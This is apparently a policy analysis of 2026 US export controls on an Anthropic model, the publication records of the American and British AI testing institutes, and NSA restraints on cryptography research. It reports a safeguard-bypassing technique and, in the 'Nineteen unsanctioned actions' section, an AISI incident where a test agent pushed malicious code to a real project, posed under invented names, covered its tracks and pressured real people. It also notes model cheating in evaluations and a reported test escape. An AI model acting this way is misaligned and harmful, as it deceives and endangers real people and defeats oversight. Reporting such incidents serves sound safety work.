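Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. It imposes this requirement through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company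 that takes effect immediately. The department had earlier used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

An export letter, unlike classification, can restrict a private company's product that is already on public sale, without anyone marking anything secret. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export-control decisions from public comment and most ordinary judicial review, and generally shields licence applications from freedom-of-information requests.

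Export control was less restrictive than classification in one respect, since Anthropic could discuss the order publicly. The company announced it the same evening, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Without those disclosures, the public might have known only that two products had stopped working. Members of Congress knew little more than the public. In a letter to the Commerce Department on 18 June, a group of House members said they based their understanding of the order on "publicly available accounts" and talks with experts (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

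The law probably does not reach this far. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it a considerable stretch to call that a "release" of technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as something other than an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

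Under the department's rules, showing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. That weakens a reply the department could make, that foreign developers copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The argument for controlling weights is much stronger, because weights are the technology itself.

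Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, the company dropped the case once access returned. No court therefore ruled on these questions, and the department can make the same claim again.

### What outsiders could learn about the flaw

Most public information about the finding comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose from it. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known. It later added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then, Anthropic had tried the same task on at least eight other models.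 All of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

If Anthropic is right, the government denied foreigners an ability that a Chinese company already offered. But these tests don't show whether a variant of the technique could have reached more dangerous abilities that weaker models lack. CyberScoop reported that officials reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

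Few people could check either side's claims, and Amazon's report stayed unpublished. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes her as saying that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She thought the finding should never have led to export controls. Moussouris is a well-known specialist, but she is only one reader, and she got the report from the company it concerned. Nobody else could repeat the experiment on Fable 5 while the model was switched off.

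The fix is a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic did not say how many attempts the 99% figure is based on, or how well the classifier handles reworded versions of the technique. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get past the classifier are too vague to help an attacker, and it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

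Lutnick judged on 26 June that appropriate safeguards were in place, but did not publicly explain why. Anthropic reported that CAISI had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have published this assessment. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why the government acted.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export bureau, told a House hearing in July that the order followed an evaluation of the risks, and denied that it was based on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His account and Anthropic's could both be true, since strong safeguards may still be too weak for a very capable model, but only the assessments could show whether they are.

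After 1 July, outsiders could at least attack the repaired Fable 5 and report what they found through a programme Anthropic opened. Their attempts are a fair test of the product, but outsiders can't learn from them how serious the original finding was or whether the government would have accepted a smaller repair.

### The case for speed, and the missing standard

Officials had good reasons to act quickly. Fable 5 was already in public use, and normal rulemaking takes months. Publishing the technique would have taught more people to use it. The warning also had some credibility because it came from a company that had invested in Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the government then issued the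 order "reluctantly". A Lawfare article also faults Anthropic for dismissing the government's concerns.

These reasons support a fast temporary order and silence about the technique. They don't explain why nobody had set out how serious a flaw must be before the government takes a model off the market. Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so recalling a model for one would halt new releases across the industry. It also acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to rate such flaws. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale based on four questions:

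- How far does the technique take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
- How easily could someone else find or obtain it?

On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first question. The government has not said how it would answer any of them.

Kessler confirmed at the hearing that the order had not gone through an interagency review. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications, but "is informed" letters do not need their approval. He added that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take the voluntary test in Executive Order 14409, which makes the test look less voluntary. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing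 rules that apply equally to everyone, but Kessler did not think that more regulation meant more security.

Without a standard, a political motive is also hard to rule out. The Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. A published test for withdrawing models would have let outsiders check whether officials had treated Anthropic as they would treat its competitors. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

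Nothing public suggests that the case depended on secret intelligence. A private company found the flaw, and CAISI is a civilian body. The government contributed the power to withdraw a product within hours. Using that power may have required keeping the technique secret, but once Anthropic had blocked the technique, officials could have published their reasons and the test the fix had to pass.

### Customers, researchers and allies

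Foreign users lost both models without warning. Banks and law firms were among those affected (Bergen and Nussbaum, *Trump's Anthropic Crackdown Sets Off AI Alarms for US Allies*). The European Union had spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026).

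At the G7 summit in Evian on 17 June, President Emmanuel Macron led talks on letting allies use the most advanced models through trusted partners (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). Two weeks later, the Commission still hoped to get Mythos and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). An official from the United Arab Emirates told Axios that trusted countries should help set export controls so that they could apply similar standards at home.

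The order also interrupted safety work. Lutnick's first letter made no known exception for foreign government testers, including the UK AISI, which had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Chatham House argues that shutting out such institutes weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. American researchers outside the company lost access too, because Anthropic had switched the models off for everyone. Rozenshtein warned that the controls might bar some of the Anthropic researchers needed to fix the problem.

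SC Media reported that more than 100 computer-security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They feared that defenders would lose a tool while attackers kept theirs. This is a strong argument for lifting the controls on Mythos 5, which only selected defenders had, but a weaker one for Fable 5, which attackers could also use.

### RUSI on access as a security decision

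Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, examined the order in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. She sees it as securitisation, meaning that a few people now decide, on national security grounds and on terms others cannot see, who may use frontier models. She accepts that these models deserve security attention and that developers may reasonably release them in stages, but objects that nobody has published the criteria or given those left out a way to appeal.

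Hurel distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators and for defenders repairing their own systems. These groups need different things from a model, but Lutnick sorted users only by nationality in his first letter. Hurel expects three harms from decisions of this kind.

The first is fragmentation. Each developer and each government sets its own terms, and evaluators have no shared idea of how much access they need. The second is the exclusion of every country except the United States. The third is capture, which she considers the most serious. A developer that bargains alone with Washington may have to shape its products to suit officials, and one that the Pentagon has labelled a security risk has little power to refuse.

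Anthropic's promises of 30 June give her view some support. The company offered the government expanded early access to its models and their safeguards. It also offered staff and computing power for official tests, and its threat reports before publication. But it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years, and most of these steps could make its models safer, so the promises are weak evidence of capture. Outsiders cannot tell, however, whether officials asked for anything else.

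Hurel contrasts the American approach with the EU's AI Act, under which the AI Office can also demand access to a model. Articles 91 and 92 set out that power, so a company can read what the regulator may ask for. The contrast is fair as far as the rules go, but the AI Office keeps much of what it learns confidential. Hurel also notes that developers are reluctant to open their models to a regulator.

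An allied government that relies on an American model to protect its hospitals or banks cannot prepare to meet a standard it has never seen, and it has no obvious place to appeal if it suddenly loses access. It can bargain for trusted status, but it would still depend on the United States. It can pay for its own model, as a British group that includes the arms maker BAE Systems plans to do, though matching the best American models would be expensive. Or it can use open-weight models, which nobody abroad can switch off. Many of the most popular are Chinese, and Singapore's national programme already builds on one, Alibaba's Qwen. If many countries chose open-weight models, American officials would have influence over fewer of the models in use, and American tests before release would protect fewer people.

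Hurel would start with a small amount of disclosure: common terms for levels of access, the criteria that trigger a review, and what an organisation must do to count as trusted. Formal standards could follow, and some details could stay classified. RUSI runs a taskforce on secure access to frontier models, so it has an interest in such work. Hurel concedes that a shared standard would not remove the pressure on developers. It also would not stop a commerce secretary from sending another letter, but allies would know beforehand which of their organisations were likely to lose access and could arrange a substitute.

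## The British and American testing institutes after their turn to security

UK AISI tests many of the same models as CAISI, its American counterpart, and publishes far more about them. The Commerce Department cited unpublished work by CAISI to defend its export controls.

The British and American institutes were very similar at first. Both were called the AI Safety Institute, and in April 2024 they agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share findings, staff and access. In 2025 both dropped "safety" from their names and concentrated on threats to national security. If testing for security had to be secret, both should have published less after that.

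### Britain's new name and its critics

The British government renamed its institute on 14 February 2025. According to *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), a comment from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, the new scope covered harms with a clear perpetrator: biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It left out bias and freedom of speech. The institute also announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence.

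The Center for AI Policy feared that work on misuse would crowd out work on malfunction. It compared this to worrying only about who flies an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. It argued that AI systems had already strategically deceived people and resisted being shut down, and that companies would soon use them to run water supplies and electricity grids.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute worried more about the quality of the checks. In her statement on the change, she warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would approve AI systems for defence use before they were ready (Khlaaf, 2025). She wanted evaluators to be insulated from industry partnerships.

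The Center's fear has not come true so far. Since the change, AISI has published a test of whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers, a study of how to detect models that deliberately underperform, and a check on whether recent models would sabotage safety research. In February 2026 it announced grants for 60 projects on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In July it reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. This work concerns faults in the systems themselves, which can occur without a human attacker. The institute does seem to have stopped working on bias, which appears in none of the titles of its publications since the change.

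Khlaaf's fear is harder to check. The institute has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and tests Anthropic's and OpenAI's models by voluntary agreement, so it is not insulated from industry. It has still published unflattering results about their products. But none of the titles describes a test of a military system, so outsiders cannot judge whether it examines AI for defence, or how thoroughly.

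In December 2025 AISI released its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of its tests. The UK government wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) that it wanted to build trust and improve public understanding. It also said that the institute shares its findings with companies and national security partners, and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists. Publication evidently did not deter these partners from working with the institute.

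### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

In July 2026, an AI agent in one of AISI's experiments pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code. AISI published an account in August, *Incident Report* (2026), with a longer technical report.

Researchers compared two "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which an AI agent has to complete a task such as finding a protected piece of data. They ran seven models a total of 122 times. They gave the agents access to the open internet so the agents could download tools, and they switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. The public cannot use the models without those filters.

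On the morning of 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. Staff soon found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun about three days earlier, on 25 July.

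The institute counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 exceeded its task in about a fifth of its runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The difference is suggestive, but the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts and files it had left behind. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single sustained effort.

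This agent researched the project's maintainers before approaching one of them under invented names. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered switching to a new identity. It also sent files to real people to try to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run the files. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that several attempts had nearly succeeded and failed only because people were careful.

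AISI blamed this partly on its own design. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to the agent within the permitted scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, no monitor watched the runs live, and staff had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved. But some agents misbehaved even when their instructions were sufficient to solve the task as intended. The institute could not say when the agent understood that its targets were real, or how often models would misbehave outside a test.

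Publishing this embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic, but it let other testers check their own setups for the same weaknesses. The institute needed some secrecy at first. It told GitHub before going public, and the two removed what the agent had left behind, which took weeks but did not require classification.

The institute also published its follow-up work. On 28 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. In October it described the changes to its own security and examined why Mythos 5 had acted as it did.

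### What CAISI had published before the halt

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American institute CAISI in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. But most of the duties he gave CAISI concerned national security. It would make voluntary agreements with developers, compare American systems with those of adversaries, and look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems. It would also "lead unclassified evaluations" of abilities that might endanger the country, such as helping people hack or make biological and chemical weapons.

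Because its evaluations are unclassified, nothing in CAISI's remit makes their results secret. Someone has to decide not to publish them.

Before it was renamed CAISI, the American institute published results on American models. It worked with UK AISI to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and they reported on both in late 2024. After the renaming, its public reports turned to Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security, and criticised their censorship. That November it assessed Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which NIST described as only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. It assessed DeepSeek again in the spring of 2026.

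CAISI kept testing American models before release during this time. In 2025 it published a notice about its work with American developers, and its reports on Chinese models included American scores for comparison, but it does not seem to have published a full report on any American model after December 2024. Most of what it learned about unreleased American models therefore stayed private for about eighteen months before anyone told it to stop publishing.

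### A deleted page and an order to pause

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published by the AI news site *Transformer*, attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, promised "independent, rigorous measurement science" when CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Fall resigned in July, after three months.

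Before the month ended, the Commerce Department deleted the page that had announced the agreements. The page had said that government scientists would check the companies' models for hacking, military misuse and other security risks before release. The department gave no explanation and later redirected the link to CAISI's general website, as The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* recounts. The agreements still seem to be in place, but the public lost the official description of what the companies had agreed to, even though the text had never been secret and news sites had already reported it.

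On 9 June, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was to continue testing models internally. Some officials complained that the executive order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI policy.

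Nobody has published the instruction, so its exact terms are unknown. It may have been only a conversation. Because it was not a decision to classify, it needed no written justification or end date.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected on 30 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role and wanted the two agencies to work together. He argued that published findings help other researchers and the companies that design tests, and that CAISI had warned American businesses away from unsafe products through its reports on DeepSeek. He asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

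No reply from Cairncross or Kratsios appears to be public. Seventeen days after the letter, CAISI published a report on a Chinese model.

### The July reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall ability matched that of an OpenAI model released six months before it, and its hacking ability matched that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. It refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

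On 23 July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had launched the model a week earlier and planned to release the weights within days. The institutes used two tests to measure how well it could hack.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, a model has to build the most powerful attack it can, with partial credit for steps such as crashing the program. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the ExploitBench scores to one decimal place.

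| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, on average | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| Tasks with full code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Step reached in the network attack, of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 11 |

Kimi K3 was therefore well behind, but it could still do harm. It completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models managed six and seven. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real attack would be harder. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this.

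The report came out four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the weights, so companies had a little time to prepare.

### Representative Khanna's questions

Neither July report deals with propaganda or censorship, which CAISI had examined in DeepSeek's models the year before. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, raised this omission in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He pointed out that under Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and, "as appropriate", publish the results.

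Khanna asked four questions and wanted answers by 1 September:

- Why had the White House removed Burns and Fall, and why had CAISI taken down the testing agreements and stopped publishing assessments?
- What would the department do about Kimi K3's weak safeguards, and about reports that the model had escaped from a test onto the internet?
- How would it measure the danger from Chinese open-weight models while CAISI had no permanent director?
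- Would CAISI test future Chinese models for propaganda?

His letter is not entirely reliable, since he writes in one place that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him. But his question about propaganda is a good one. Security hardly explains the omission, because a finding that a chatbot avoids certain subjects in Chinese history would not help anyone attack a network. Outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI has stopped running these tests or only stopped publishing them.

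Lutnick does not appear to have answered publicly. The director of NIST was also acting director of CAISI when Khanna wrote, and CAISI still had no permanent leader in November.

### What has appeared since

In the autumn CAISI changed its name again, to CAISSI, after Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes how NASA handled the order. CAISSI still has the task of leading unclassified evaluations, according to its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

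The administration also planned to move three senior officials from CAISSI to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information on 12 October. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the unit, so Cairncross already shared control of CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

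ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the unit had "stopped publishing its research". This is too broad, because the unit's list of notices at NIST includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model from August, and advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. In late October, Scale AI also published DualChem, a set of questions for judging the risk from AI models in chemistry, developed in partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

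On 24 November CAISSI released draft guidance on measuring uplift, which is how much more people can do with an AI model than without it. Anthropic's trial with chemists measured this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February 2027. Outside scientists can therefore criticise the government's proposed methods for measuring danger, although they cannot see what its own testers have found.

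By early December the list of notices contained no assessment of an American model from after the June instruction. American results have appeared only for comparison with Chinese ones, and in less detail over time. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI named three American models and gave their scores. The text of the Kimi K3 report refers only to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". The best American score on ExploitBench was 57.2% in the GLM-5.2 assessment, but the American average was 76.2% in the Kimi K3 report. The testers may have included newer models or changed the set-up, but readers cannot tell which from the text.

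### What selective publication does to trust

The reports on Chinese models look sound. CAISI explained its methods and reproduced two of Z.ai's own results to check that it was running GLM-5.2 properly. It also reported where the model did well, for example in resisting attempts to hijack it. AISI published a separate comparison of open-weight and closed models in July, and found that GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. CAISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 falls within that range.

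The damage comes from which findings CAISI publishes. Someone who read only its reports would learn that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones, which is probably true, but not that an American model had tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code. An agency that publishes the faults of foreign products but not those of domestic ones will look like a trade promoter, even if every report is accurate.

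The managers' other duties make this worse. Kratsios has publicly accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, and he also helps to manage the officials who assess Moonshot's models. He may well be right, and Britain's part in the Kimi K3 report makes it unlikely that he influenced the result, but the reports that CAISSI writes alone lack that safeguard.

The unit's silence also makes its approval of American models less credible. The public heard CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards only from Anthropic, which could choose what to pass on. Foreign buyers have little reason to rely on praise from a tester that has not publicly found fault with an American product since 2024.

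Access to models may explain some of the difference. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission, but it needs an American company's agreement to test an unreleased model with the safeguards off, and the company may insist on confidentiality. But UK AISI depends on the same companies' goodwill, and it still published its findings on the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026.

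### Whether testing for security needs secrecy

The June instruction was reportedly given because officials were still choosing a classified threshold for hacking ability. This made some sense, since a series of public scores might have helped outsiders guess the threshold. But officials finished the framework in early August, and no report on an American model has followed.

CAISI published such scores in its own July report, so it is hard to argue that they are too dangerous to print. A spy deciding which American model to steal could learn from the report that Mythos Preview was the best of the three at building attacks, while GPT-5.5 was the best at hacking puzzles, with 70.5% against 65.6%. CAISI had measured both with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. The argument for withholding scores is stronger for models a company has not yet announced, since a foreign intelligence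 service may not know they exist.

CAISI has also shown how to protect test questions without classifying them, by keeping the questions of several tests private and publishing only a description and the scores. In one of these tests, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another language. GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 14 percentage points on a well-known public programming test but by 38 on PortBench. The two tests differ in other ways, but this pattern would be expected if developers had trained their models on the public questions. CAISI's biology test measures how readily and in how much detail a model answers sensitive questions, but not whether the answers are right, so CAISI can publish the score as information about the safeguards without disclosing any biology.

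Neither institute's published work seems to have needed secret knowledge of the kind the NNSA brought to its nuclear tests. Hacking tests that draw on the NSA's own methods might need it, but the NSA could run those separately. Both institutes are in civilian parts of government and cover much the same threats, so their subject matter does not explain why the British institute publishes and the American one mostly does not. The British government had decided that publication was part of its institute's job, while in Washington the officials who run cyber policy took charge of the decision to publish.

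That openness depends on access, which Washington can influence. On 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that UK AISI would not get to test the two companies' newest models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month. Saillofest (2026), in *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA*, attributed the refusals to the American government, which wanted to see new models first, though they also came soon after the incident report, which had been awkward for Anthropic. UK AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra three days after Kelly's report, so it had not lost all access, but it may have had to wait for some models until they were on sale. If that becomes the rule, the only government testers who see an American model before its release will be ones who do not publish their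 findings.

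## Cryptography research and the NSA, 1977 to December 2026

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. Bank payments, software updates and most web traffic depend on it. In late 2026 the NSA, which breaks codes and protects the government's messages, reportedly asked the leading AI companies to stop looking for weaknesses in widely used encryption. The agency had tried to restrain civilian researchers almost fifty years earlier, and much more is known about how that attempt ended.

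### A letter about export law

Until the 1970s, few people outside governments did serious research on codes. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with a published key but only the recipient has the separate key that opens it. In 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical version, RSA.

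On 7 July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, whose members were about to discuss cryptography at a conference at Cornell University. He warned that arms export rules covered technical data about encryption, so authors might need a licence before foreigners could hear or read their papers. Meyer did not mention his employer, but reporters at the journal *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. The agency denied prompting the letter, and the Senate Intelligence Committee later accepted that he had acted on his own.

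The letter still had an effect. Stanford's lawyers worried about two graduate students who were due to speak, so Hellman presented their papers for them. MIT stopped mailing the RSA report for several months, although thousands of *Scientific American* readers had asked for it.

In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers told the president's science adviser that the government could not constitutionally use the export rules to make scientists get a licence before publishing ideas about cryptography. Most researchers learned of this advice only about two years later, through congressional hearings.

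### Two secrecy orders and an appeal

The government could also use the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. Under the Act, the patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, and if an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. This applies even to private inventors who have never taken government money. Breaking an order could bring two years in prison. Unlike "born secret" nuclear data, an idea comes under the Act only if someone applies for a patent on it, so the Act did not restrict a professor who published without applying for one.

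In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a device that encrypted data. Carl Nicolai, an inventor in Seattle, received one for a cheap voice scrambler. Both men went to the press, and Davida's chancellor protested to Washington. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. The NSA's director, Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, later admitted that Davida's order was a mistake.

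Inman then argued his case in public, which no NSA director had done before. In an interview with *Science* in 1978 and a speech in January 1979, he warned that open publication could help foreign governments protect their messages from the NSA and could also expose American messages. He wanted legal authority over cryptography like the government's authority over nuclear information. Few researchers could judge whether he was right, because the evidence of damage was classified.

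Funding could also give the NSA control over research. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for the cryptographic part of his research, because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he feared the agency could then classify his results. After protests, the foundation agreed to pay.

### Voluntary pre-publication review

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought the two sides together in a study group. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial of pre-publication review instead of the law Inman wanted. Davida dissented, arguing that no restraint was justified.

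Under the scheme, an author sent the NSA a copy of a manuscript and could submit it to a journal at the same time. The agency was supposed to answer quickly. It could ask the author to change, delay or withhold the paper, and it had to explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could turn to a small advisory committee that included people from outside the agency. The author could still publish the paper even if the NSA and the committee objected.

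No reliable full count of the papers appears to be public, but the total was probably no more than a few hundred over the decade. The agency rarely asked for changes, which might mean that the review was harmless or that authors with sensitive results did not submit them.

The scheme faded because people could ignore it without penalty and because the field outgrew it. Cryptographers started holding their own annual conference in 1981, and many of the best were foreigners with no reason to consult an American agency. In January 1987 the patent office, at the army's request, put a secrecy order on a method for proving one's identity without revealing a password. Shamir and two colleagues had devised the method in Israel and had already lectured on it abroad and in the United States. The government soon withdrew the order, reportedly with the NSA's help. Two years later the NSA asked Xerox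 not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's at Stanford, but someone passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### The 1985 rule: classify it or leave it alone

The dispute over cryptography research was part of a larger one over scientific openness. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was collecting American science from universities and conferences, and officials tried to restrict unclassified papers and foreign visitors. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that open university research accounted for very little of what the Soviet Union obtained.

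Reagan accepted most of the panel's reasoning on 21 September 1985, when he signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control over such research, the government must classify it. The government may not restrict how scientists carry out or report unclassified fundamental research unless a statute allows it. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed in 2001 that the policy still applied.

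NSDD-189 stopped officials from informally asking scientists to hold back unclassified results. But it covers only federally funded work at universities and laboratories, leaves export law in place and excludes research that companies keep for themselves. An AI company that funds its own research and doesn't publish it therefore gets no protection from the directive, even for a theorem that would be protected if a mathematician had proved it with a federal grant.

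### Two discoveries kept secret

Researchers later learned that government cryptographers and their partners had been well ahead of them. Two discoveries that governments kept secret show that the harms and benefits of secrecy can vary widely from case to case.

One was public-key encryption itself. In a small example of RSA, the recipient picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, publishes their product, 33, and an exponent, 3, and keeps another exponent, 7, secret. To send the number 4, someone raises it to the third power to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. An eavesdropper who works out that 33 is 3 times 11 can calculate the secret exponent. Real keys use primes hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a way for an ordinary computer to find such primes from their product in a reasonable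 time.

James Ellis, at the British code-breaking agency GCHQ, described the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found essentially the RSA method in 1973, four years before the MIT group, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found the technique that Diffie and Hellman published two years later. GCHQ told the NSA, but neither agency seems to have made much use of the discovery at first, partly because computers were slow. GCHQ did not let Cocks describe the work publicly until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

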